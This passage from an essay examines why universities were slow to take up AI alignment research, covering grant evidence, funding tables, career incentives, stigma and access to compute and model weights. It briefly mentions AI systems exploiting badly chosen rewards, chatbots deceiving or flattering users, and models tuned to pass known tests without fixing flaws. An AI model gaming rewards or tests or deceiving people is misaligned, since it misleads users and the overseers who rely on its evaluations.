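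Ayoubi and Pezzoni later acknowledged that their study had not shown whether the panels were wrong. The Swiss funder has since made its demand for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

### Risk, novelty and computer science

American evidence is more mixed. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant produced extreme hits and failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. On every measure, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was lower than for the safest tenth, with gaps of 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. But novel grants had higher renewal rates, so a study that uses novelty as a proxy for risk, as the ERC study does, may be measuring something else.

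The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States, funded many novel projects. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, scored about 170,000 NSF and NIH grants by how much their summaries differed from recent ones. Average novelty rose at both agencies between 2010 and 2016, and papers from the more novel grants were cited more. The data don't include rejected proposals, so they can't show whether panels welcomed novelty or held it to a higher standard.

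From 1990 to 2006, NSF programme managers could award up to $200,000 over two years to a speculative project without outside review. Matt Clancy's *Can taste beat peer review?* reports that they could spend up to 5% of the agency's budget this way, but that a 2001 review found them spending about 0.6%. A quarter of the winners said that an extremely important reason for applying was that a panel would have found their idea too risky, novel or controversial. A similar scheme replaced this one, so an academic with an odd alignment project in 2015 needed to persuade one official rather than a panel, though the low spending under the earlier scheme suggests that officials were cautious too.

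Most of this evidence comes from biology and medicine, where a laboratory without a grant soon runs out of staff and materials. Grants should matter less in computer science. A computer scientist can do theory with a whiteboard, and in 2016 could run many useful experiments on a few machines. Teaching jobs and company gifts also support some students, and a failed experiment uses up months of a grant rather than years. But a professor who wants a group of five students still has to find several hundred thousand dollars a year.

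Veugelers and colleagues describe a study of the UK council that funds engineering and the physical sciences, including computing, in which new and diverse teams were less likely to win grants. They also describe a study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals, in which success fell as proposals drew on more distant fields. That pattern could have hurt a proposal combining machine learning with philosophy, but it would not have hurt an ordinary reinforcement learning proposal that included an off switch. None of these studies looked at alignment.

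### The money on offer

Whatever panels thought of the alignment proposals they received, for years no large public programme asked for any. Private donors moved first. The main sources open to university researchers, with the amounts their funders announced, were:

| Year | Funder and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit: 37 projects on safe and beneficial AI | about $7 million |
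| 2016 | Open Philanthropy: Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy: fellowships for seven doctoral students | $1.1 million over five years |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy: renewal for the Berkeley centre | $11.4 million over five years |
| 2023 | NSF: first awards under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million of a planned $20 million |
| 2024 | UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency: Safeguarded AI | £59 million |
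| 2024 | Canadian government: AI safety institute, including research grants | C$50 million over five years |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, a charity: 27 projects on the science of AI safety | $10 million |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy: open call for technical safety research | about $40 million |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners: the Alignment Project | £15 million at launch, about £27 million by early 2026 |

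The rows can't simply be added up, because companies and nonprofits could compete for some of this money, several programmes also paid for safety work outside alignment, and the Canadian sum covers a whole institute. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also contributed to the NSF programme, so even the first sizeable American public scheme was partly privately funded.

Early funding for alignment research was small. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2015 grants, which totalled $7 million and averaged about $190,000 per project. If a doctoral student costs a grant $90,000 a year, the total would have supported about 26 students for three years. The grants were spread over several years, but together they equalled 0.6% of the roughly $1.1 billion that the US government reported spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone.

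By 2023 the NSF was spending more than $700 million a year on AI. Its first safe-learning awards came to about 1.6% of a year's AI spending, almost the same as safety's 1.5% share of papers at the three main conferences that year. The two figures measure different things, and the NSF also supported safety research through its general programmes. Still, the agency made little effort to attract researchers who weren't already interested in the subject. Transformer reports that federal agencies still have a "limited appetite" for alignment research, which is one reason the field relies on donors.

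Public funders earmarked little money for alignment before 2023, but this was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because they earmarked little for most topics in machine learning. Professors funded work on image recognition and game-playing programs largely through general grants, and could have proposed work on reward hacking to the panels that awarded them. An earmarked programme matters most for a subject that the general panels would reject, and no one has published counts of how many alignment proposals those panels received or turned down.

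### Few grants or few applicants

Public agencies mostly respond to proposals. If hardly any professors wanted to work on alignment, officials had little reason to create a programme for it, and the lack of money would be a result of academia's slow uptake rather than its cause.

Nearly 300 applicants sought grants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, about eight for every project it funded. That counts against the idea that funders had nobody to support. But the call was broad enough to include economics, law and autonomous weapons, so not all of the applicants can have been ready to study misaligned AI, and some presumably reworded descriptions of their existing work to fit the call.

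Alignment researchers did not press hard for public money, either, and some opposed it. They argued that officials could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that large amounts of grant money would fill the field with projects that were alignment research in name only. Others replied that the field was still smaller than linguistics, that private funders also often relied on superficial signs of quality, and that public money pays for a lot of excellent pure mathematics. Because advocates disagreed, agencies that did not fund alignment research faced little pressure to start.

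A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same worry about relabelling. The commenter predicted that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the right words to its press releases. The commenter thought it safer to fund a specific project by a specific professor, because a funder can compare that with projects elsewhere. The post's author wanted much more alignment research at universities but did not think money was the main obstacle, and pointed to a shortage of experienced researchers who could supervise students.

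Some evidence supports this objection. Winning an ERC grant did not make scientists' work more novel overall, and *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, a later comparison by Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, likewise found that funded researchers kept to established knowledge. Several projects in the NSF's safe-learning programme aimed to keep robots or vehicles with learned components within safe limits, which control engineers had been doing for years. That work may be valuable, but the programme did not necessarily create new interest in alignment.

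The Berkeley centre is a better example of what targeted money can do. Open Philanthropy funded a professor who already wanted to do alignment research, and the grant let him build a group to work on it. Some of the students who joined later might otherwise have written theses on something else.

### The timing of the rise

Private funding came before most of the early academic work. The first large grants date from 2015 and 2016, and more than half of the safety papers at the main conferences in 2019 were linked to AI safety organisations or funders. Donors probably made some of that work possible, but they did not start a wider movement, since safety papers were still rare four years after the first grants.

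Safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before the big public programmes could have produced many papers. Authors submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, and the NSF announced its first safe-learning awards only in autumn 2023. A new grant usually takes a year or more to produce a paper, because the professor first has to recruit someone to do the research. The British and Canadian programmes came later still.

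Larger private budgets may have helped in those years, but most of the new authors had no visible connection to the dedicated organisations or funders. General research grants, fellowships and teaching probably supported those at universities. In interpretability, funders may even have been looking for researchers to support. In 2024, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe included "Funders need grant recipients" in a list of reasons why academics were taking up the subject.

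The later programmes may well have helped sustain the growth after 2024, and a few early groups probably depended on small dedicated grants to exist. But if thousands of researchers could take up safety on ordinary funding once they wanted to, a lack of earmarked grants can't be the main reason so few had done so in 2019.

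## Publication incentives and career risk

A grant can pay for a student to study alignment for a few years, but the student then needs a job, and the professor needs results to win the next grant. Even with funding, both could have decided that alignment was a poor topic, for two reasons.

Publication incentives favour topics that yield several papers a year with measurable gains. Someone working on image recognition in 2016 could change a method and report a higher score on a standard set of test images within months. Alignment had few standard tests, so a newcomer might have spent most of a year deciding what to measure. Career risk is the expected loss from being known for a topic that advisers, hiring committees or peers do not respect. Slow publication and low respect can occur separately, so solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other.

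### A student and a professor choose a topic

An example with invented numbers shows how publication incentives and career risk combine. A doctoral student and a tenured professor are each choosing between a benchmark topic, which would produce five papers over the next few years, and an alignment topic, which would produce three. Both think the alignment topic is more worthwhile in itself, by 12 points on a scale where the student values a faculty job 100 points above the next best job.

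Each paper raises the student's chance of a faculty job by 5 percentage points, and a reputation for working on alignment lowers it by 10. The professor already has a permanent job and gains 1 point in pay and standing from each paper. If the professor works on alignment, there is a 10% chance of losing a grant or an honour worth 20 points.

| | Student | Tenured professor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value of alignment for its own sake | +12 | +12 |
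| Two fewer papers | −(2 × 5% × 100) = −10 | −(2 × 1) = −2 |
| Career risk | −(10% × 100) = −10 | −(10% × 20) = −2 |
| Net gain from choosing alignment | −8 | +8 |

The professor chooses alignment and the student does not, although they care about it equally. Removing either penalty would raise the student's total from −8 to +2, so the student would choose alignment too.

Other people in the same positions could choose differently. If a student would be fairly happy at a company or nonprofit, and so values a faculty job only 50 points more, both penalties halve and alignment comes out 2 points ahead. A professor has spent years building expertise in the old topic and may have promised a funder more work on it. If changing subject subtracts 10 points, the professor's total falls from +8 to −2. Assistant professors are in the worst position, since they have an established line of work to give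 up and a job they could still lose.

If the model is right, the first academics to take up alignment will be tenured professors whose work is already close to it and students who care about it unusually strongly or don't mind leaving academia, and the last will be assistant professors.

Several early entrants fit this explanation. Russell had tenure. Krueger says in *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion hosted by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that worry about human extinction was one of the things that drew him into AI. Victoria Krakovna became interested as a graduate student at Harvard and went on to work at DeepMind. Gillian Hadfield, an established professor of law and economics, heard about alignment from her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and found it close to her existing work on institutions. These examples are a weak test because all of these people stayed in the field and became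 well known. A better test would compare when researchers at each career stage wrote their first alignment paper.

### How often scientists try something new

Outside machine learning, there is good evidence that most scientists choose safe topics. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied 6.46 million biomedical abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had tagged with two or more chemicals. They treated two chemicals in the same abstract as linked and checked whether anyone had linked them before. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

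These shares barely changed, even though the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most untried links are probably not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were still passing up good ones.

They then asked whether caution led to more citations. In their first three years, papers with only familiar links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. For a scientist who wants as many citations as possible and gets none if a project fails, trying a new link is worthwhile only if it is at least 8.38 / 11.00 = 76% as likely to lead to a paper as a familiar project. For a new chemical, the figure is 8.38 / 12.90 = 65%.

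Foster and colleagues think that risky projects fail more often than this, so the cautious choice usually earns more citations. They can't measure the failure rate directly, because failed projects leave no abstracts to count. The three-year window also disadvantages new ideas, which tend to gather citations late. But winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than typical authors, which suggests that some scientists accept worse odds for a chance at a major discovery.

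UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), a press release accompanying the journal version, uses a young researcher under pressure to publish often as its example of a cautious scientist. The example is plausible, but the study pooled all the papers from each year and did not compare younger scientists with older ones.

### What influential machine learning papers emphasised

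Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what machine learning researchers said was good about their own work. They took the 100 most-cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, noting every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. The most common were:

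- performance, in 96% of papers
- generalization, meaning that a method works on new data or tasks, in 89%
- building on past work, in 88%
- quantitative evidence, in 85%
- efficiency, in 84%
- novelty, in 77%

The novelty in the papers was usually a new method or theoretical result. Very few presented a new philosophical argument, or the use of an old method in a new area, as their contribution. Only 15% justified how the work met a need in society, and 68% mentioned no such need. One paper discussed possible harms, and one other only mentioned them.

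These figures only cover papers up to 2019, but alignment research was scarce at the conferences in that period. They suggest that its importance to society, the main argument for working on it, would have counted for little with reviewers. Influential papers seldom made that kind of argument, and authors had no obvious reason to start. An experimental alignment paper could still do well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, for example, offered a method, measurements and a clear link to earlier work.

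The readers agreed only moderately about which qualities a given paper promoted, so the gap between 84% and 89% means little. They agreed much more about whether a paper discussed harms. A more serious limit is that Birhane and colleagues had no comparison group of rarely cited papers, which may have stressed performance just as much. If so, the emphasis was a convention that everyone followed and did not explain the citations. A follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), leaves the relation of such values to citations, funding and seniority for future work.

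### The cost of changing subject

Machine learning researchers had recently faced a similar choice over deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Most thought it impractical until 2012, when a network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals on a standard image recognition test. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in the ten years before AlexNet. For each year up to 2022, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones.

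After 2012, researchers who moved away from their old work tended to publish less but have more influence per paper. A score 10 points lower, meaning a larger move, went with about 0.28 fewer papers a year at the two conferences and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points higher. The citation advantage was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew only later, so an assistant professor who changed direction in 2013 could have come up for tenure with fewer papers and little gain in citations.

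Changing subjects is more clearly linked to publishing fewer papers than to being cited more. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers and found that those who stuck to their subject published 0.84 more papers a year than those who changed. Their citation rank was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The main count left out ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, so it may have missed some papers by those who changed subjects, but adding ICLR papers did not change the main results.

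Productive researchers were the least likely to change subject. Each extra paper a researcher published in one year was associated with a similarity score about 3 points higher the next year. The model predicts this pattern if people whose current subject is going well have a lot to lose by changing it, though they may also have stayed because they liked their work.

Deep learning turned out to be an excellent subject to move into, and AlexNet's performance on the ImageNet benchmark had given researchers a number to judge it by. A researcher considering alignment in 2016 could also expect to publish less while changing subjects, but had no comparable result to judge alignment by and couldn't know whether the rest of the field would follow.

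### Mockery, taboo and advice to students

The evidence on career risk consists mostly of personal accounts, and Krueger's is the most detailed. He started graduate work at Montreal in 2013 and was soon arguing about AI and human extinction with nearly everyone he met in the field. *Diary of a Doomer*, his series of posts about those years, describes open mockery at first, though people had become polite by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and mention their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him as if he belonged to a cult and they wanted to change the subject.

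Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, remained nearly taboo even after alignment became respectable. Krueger recalls that researchers who worried about it hinted at their concern to see how others reacted before saying more. He also describes a phase when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended.

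Saphra made a similar comparison, telling Transformer that academics were as suspicious as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her remark and Krueger's both suggest that academics distrusted the people as well as the topic. If so, a professor could have avoided much of the stigma by studying the same problem under another name, such as robustness or reward design. Stigma would then have reduced the number of papers that mentioned alignment more than the amount of research on it.

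Other academics talked less about ridicule and more about practical obstacles. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, an account of one advocate's conversations, stresses that academics who want to stay in academia know they have to publish. From their point of view, telling them to drop their current work for alignment was therefore "not a reasonable proposition". It helped to suggest alignment work close to what they already did. A specialist in reinforcement learning might try reward design, and someone who built neural networks might study how to interpret them. This approach would make it easier for the professor in the example above to change subject, but it wouldn't make alignment any more respectable.

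*Analyze transcripts*, a summary of interviews with AI researchers, reports similar views. Some who were open to alignment work wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, that they had other skills and priorities, or that they would need to see examples of the risk. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Career risk can't have deterred researchers who didn't know the topic existed, though some of the other 59% may have known the idea by a different name.

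None of this shows how many researchers career risk kept out. Krueger and Krakovna stayed despite whatever they faced. Students who gave up after one discouraging talk with a supervisor are missing from these accounts, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. It could also look larger, because people who spent years defending an unpopular view may remember insults better than indifference. We also don't know what the discouraged students would have done otherwise, and some might have tried alignment for a few months and left anyway. Finding out would require a record of what happened to students who considered the subject in, say, 2016, including those who never worked on it.

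### Tenure and the people who did well anyway

Tenured professors could have worked on alignment without risking their jobs, but most of them didn't, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on career risk alone. In the example, the professor's penalties come to only 4 points, so a professor who stayed away must have seen little extra value in alignment or would have lost a lot by changing subject. The second possibility is credible, because Bao and colleagues found that productive researchers were slow to move even towards deep learning. But many professors also thought the problem was distant or unreal, and tenure would not have changed their minds.

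Tenure also protects only the professor. Students do much of the work behind a professor's papers, and they still have to find jobs. A professor who took alignment seriously might have steered a student away from it to protect the student's career. The professors in Krueger's account don't seem to have had this motive, since they called the topic a waste of time rather than a career risk.

Tenure did not protect a professor's reputation. Russell had tenure and had co-written the standard AI textbook, but Krueger reports that deep learning researchers dismissed him as a specialist in old-fashioned AI. This did Russell little practical harm because he had donors and a new centre at Berkeley, but it may have discouraged professors with less standing.

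Some established academics stayed out for reasons unrelated to publication incentives or career risk. In 2016, a friend urged Robert Trager, then a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to work on AI. Trager agreed that it was important but thought other people knew more and were better placed to help. He changed his mind after visiting Oxford in 2019, partly because he disagreed with much of what researchers there told him about politics.

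Several early alignment researchers became professors at leading universities, so a reputation for alignment did not rule out an academic career. Krueger took a tenure-track post at Cambridge and was soon supervising seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a student at Stanford, became a professor at Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell became one at MIT. These cases can't show whether working on alignment lowered the odds of being hired, because equally good candidates whom departments turned down are much harder to identify. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world for a job at a university ranked roughly in the top 50 to 100, and would have reconsidered academia if he hadn't found one.

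He also thought universities were the safer place to hold unpopular views. In *AI x-risk reduction*, an early 2021 post on why he chose academia over industry, he argued that tenure offers more security than a job at a technology company, and that companies don't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy. A former OpenAI employee later told Transformer that staff who expected the company to block a paper wondered why they should put time into the project.

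Academic freedom lets a professor pursue an unpopular topic but doesn't reward the choice. A company or nonprofit that hires someone to do alignment research has already decided to pay for that work, so the person's manager will not hold the topic against them. This difference, more than any greater tolerance of odd ideas, may explain why a few alignment teams at these organizations could grow while most professors kept their existing topics.

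### Students and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Students no longer need much persuading to work on alignment. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra said that academia was "not hurting for students". Some MATS applicants probably want jobs at companies or nonprofits, so the increase doesn't measure demand for doctoral places. Still, professors who once advised students against alignment now have a practical reason to supervise it, because some students will choose a department for its safety research.

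Reducing the two penalties can be enough to change a student's choice, even if neither disappears. In the example, suppose the alignment topic now yields four papers and the benchmark topic five, and a reputation for alignment lowers the chance of a faculty job by 5 percentage points, down from 10. A student who chooses alignment loses 5 points for the missing paper and 5 for career risk, but still comes out 2 points ahead. Publishing has probably changed more than this example assumes, since the main conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year.

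Industry jobs have also become more attractive. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Alignment may now be a good career move for a student who expects to leave academia, but universities risk losing the people they train.

Faculty hiring is harder to judge because the evidence consists of individual appointments. Krueger has returned to Montreal as a professor, Hadfield has moved to Johns Hopkins with a joint post in computer science, and Boston University has hired Saphra. All three had strong records, and Hadfield was already a senior professor, so their appointments are weak evidence of how a hiring committee treats a new graduate with a thesis on alignment. Measuring that would require comparing applicants from the same year with similar publication records, some with theses on alignment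 and others with theses on different topics.

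## Access to compute and models

A common explanation for the delay is that the most useful alignment experiments need highly capable models. On this view, universities could neither train such models nor look inside the ones that companies had trained, so the work went to the companies. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to study state-of-the-art models, and that work done without access to them can feel "less relevant".

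The nonprofits that took up alignment first also lacked such models, so lack of access can't explain why universities started later than nonprofits. It could explain why universities fell behind companies, or why academics avoided certain experiments.

### Training, running and permission

The explanation that academics lacked access to compute and models combines three obstacles with different remedies: the cost of training a model, the cost of running it, and the need for the developer's permission to examine its internals.

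Training, the most expensive step, means using enormous amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, but the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good desktop GPU. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta lets anyone download, takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in university clusters can hold. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts this to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three such GPUs, with some loss of quality.

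Permission is a separate problem, because no amount of hardware lets a professor read weights that a company keeps secret. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What a researcher can do | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attacks |
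| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | See and change everything inside the model | Interpretability, fine-tuning (further training), stronger automated attacks |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or the training method |

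Outside-the-box access does not include the other three kinds. A researcher who downloads a model's weights has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement that would give outsiders nearly all the benefits of white-box access by letting them run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

With only black-box access, an alignment researcher can find out whether a model answers a set of test questions honestly, but not why. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

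### How the gap grew

Universities used to build many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines 650 notable models and identifies those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* compares the size of academic and industry image recognition models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most recent count of notable models.

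| Period | Measure | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Share of the most compute-heavy models | about 65% | | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Early 2020s | The same | about 10% | 81% (in 2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 2021 | Average size of image recognition models | 1 | 29 times larger | Brookings |
| 2021 | Power of the hardware in NeurIPS papers | 1 | 5 times greater | Besiroglu and colleagues |
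| 2022 | New models with over a billion weights (23 in all) | 1 | 16 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 2025 | Notable new models (95 in all) | 1 | 87 | Stanford HAI |

Collaborations and other institutions account for the remaining models. The rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend, but they all point the same way. The gap in hardware is probably still widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year in American university clusters and 78% a year in industry. At those rates, capacity would roughly double at universities in five years and grow eighteenfold in industry.

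In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies and the world's top 50 universities had both increased their presence since 2012, at the expense of other universities. Elite departments could therefore have pursued alignment more easily than most, but few besides Berkeley did.

### What a typical researcher has

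Most of these figures describe the largest projects, and ordinary projects look quite different. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud provider. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their access to compute.

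A larger survey suggests that compute mattered less than is often assumed. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2022 survey answered by more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first spend the money on more researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-heavy project, though academics more often said that their needs had outgrown their access.

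This survey has some weaknesses as evidence. It counts an hour on an old GPU the same as an hour on a new one. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit their equipment, so someone who never considered training a large model would not report having rejected the idea. The survey also took place just before ChatGPT came out, when fewer people needed large language models for their work.

Still, its results are compatible with the large gaps in the table. Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 30% of industry teams at NeurIPS 2021 had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while some had hardware no better than academics had. A few very large projects can raise the industry average without changing what most company researchers use.

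### Shortages inside companies

Joining a company doesn't guarantee access to its hardware. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Six anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that. Several said that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. One added that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

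Even Nvidia, which designs GPUs, runs short of them for its own research. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division there, told a reporter that his staff's main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs. When he asks for them, he said, the chief executive may reply, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, also quotes OpenAI's president describing the job of allocating the company's GPUs as "pain and suffering".

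Transformer likewise reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do. A safety researcher who left a university for a company might therefore have gained less compute than expected. But OpenAI's Superalignment team could experiment on the company's own models, which professors could not do without its agreement, so permission to use models was probably a more dependable advantage than hardware.

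### What different experiments cost

Alignment research includes work that needs no computer and work that only a few companies can do.

Theoretical research costs little beyond salaries. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 paper on learning programs and off switches, is mostly mathematics, and a university could have paid for it as easily as DeepMind did.

Research on small models costs thousands of dollars. Suppose a group wants to know whether removing certain texts from the training data changes what a model learns to value. It has to train the model from scratch at least twice, with and without the texts. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out what this takes for Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with a billion weights. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. With better settings, four A100 GPUs could do the job in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues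 also report that reserving eight such GPUs from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, which comes to

$650,000 / (8 × 5 × 365) ≈ $45 per GPU-day

At that rate, training Pythia-1B once costs about $3,200, and the comparison costs twice as much. A group that buys the four-GPU machine pays about $85,000 but can reuse it for years. Costs rise steeply with model size, since the same machine would need 170 days to train the version with 6.9 billion weights. A group that only wants to study the inside of an existing small model can download it and skip the training.

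Researchers can test a deployed system through its interface alone. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, compared commercial face recognition systems' answers on photographs of different groups of people and showed that the systems were biased by race and gender. Their subject belongs to AI ethics, but researchers can test a chatbot for deception or flattery in the same way. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), a study that sends 10,000 questions and uses 1,000 tokens per exchange would cost $100 per round. Ten rounds on each of five models would cost $5,000. An ordinary grant could cover the study even at ten times that price.

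Experiments on a leading company's closed models require its cooperation. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published a test of whether a weaker model could control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling a system smarter than themselves. Outsiders could try the idea on open models, but to repeat the test with a comparable model of their own, they would first have had to train one. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models at tens of millions of dollars or more. Lack of access was a barrier to this last kind of research, but a well-funded university group could do the other kinds.

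### The timing

Academics did more alignment research as training language models became more expensive, which suggests that the cost of compute was not the main obstacle. Less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, according to Transformer. In 2019, training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, took about 1,000 GPUs for a day. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, by which time no university could afford to train a leading model.

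The language models of 2018 could hardly write a coherent page, so there was little point in checking whether they deceived people. A defender of the access explanation can fairly say that cheap models were therefore no use, but companies had nothing much better at the time. Researchers could still work on theory or run reinforcement learning experiments in simple games, where programs were already exploiting badly chosen rewards.

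Limited access is most plausible as an explanation for the years 2020 to 2022. From 2020, OpenAI had GPT-3, which was far more capable than earlier language models, but it did not release the weights, and hardly any university could have trained an equivalent. Academics who wanted to study the internals of a capable language model in 2021 could reasonably complain about lack of access. Safety research made up at most 1% of papers in those years, but its share had been no higher before 2020.

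Researchers' use of BERT suggests that access alone would not have been enough. Google released the language model in 2018 and let anyone download it. By 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, 65 papers at NeurIPS, about 3% of the total, studied BERT or its close relatives or used them in experiments. In the same year, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 31 safety papers. Researchers quickly took up a company's model once they had the weights, but few used it to study alignment. The comparison is imperfect because BERT was not a chatbot and posed fewer alignment questions than later models. Some researchers may also have doubted that any useful experiment was possible yet, whatever hardware they had.

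### Open weights and paid interfaces

After 2022, training a leading model became more expensive, but studying a capable one became cheaper because companies such as Meta gave away the weights of models they had trained and others sold access by the token. This meant a university group could start from a model that had cost millions of dollars to build.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) provides the best evidence of how much access to compute and models mattered. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Papers about them made up 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and industry researchers led 1,425. The researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which have downloadable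 weights.

The typical project stayed small throughout. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal and colleagues found academics could typically use. The mean was 46, because a few projects used far more. Only research on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than other work, and it accounted for 13% of the papers. Nearly all the rest ran existing models or trained them a little further.

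The median of four GPUs may be too low. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors, 46% had used more GPUs than their papers stated, often for experiments the papers left out. The sample also includes only accepted papers, so it misses projects abandoned for lack of hardware. But a median two or three times higher would not change the conclusion that thousands of academics published on capable models without training any from scratch.

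Open weights probably made much of the growth in safety research possible. More than a quarter of the safety papers at the main conferences since 2019 are about interpretability, and most interpretability methods need access to a model's internals. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to too few safety papers to account for most of the interpretability papers. Some of the other authors trained their own small models or worked at other companies, but most probably relied on weights that others had published.

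Open weights may not have started the rise in academic alignment research. Meta released the first Llama model about three months after ChatGPT appeared, so researchers gained better access to language models just as they became much more interested in them. Papers of every kind about foundation models multiplied in those years, and most were unrelated to safety. Most likely, ChatGPT and its successors gave academics a reason to study how language models behave, and open weights and paid interfaces let them do it. Without that access, much of the new interest would have led to black-box tests or to researchers applying for jobs at companies.

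### What universities can study in late 2026

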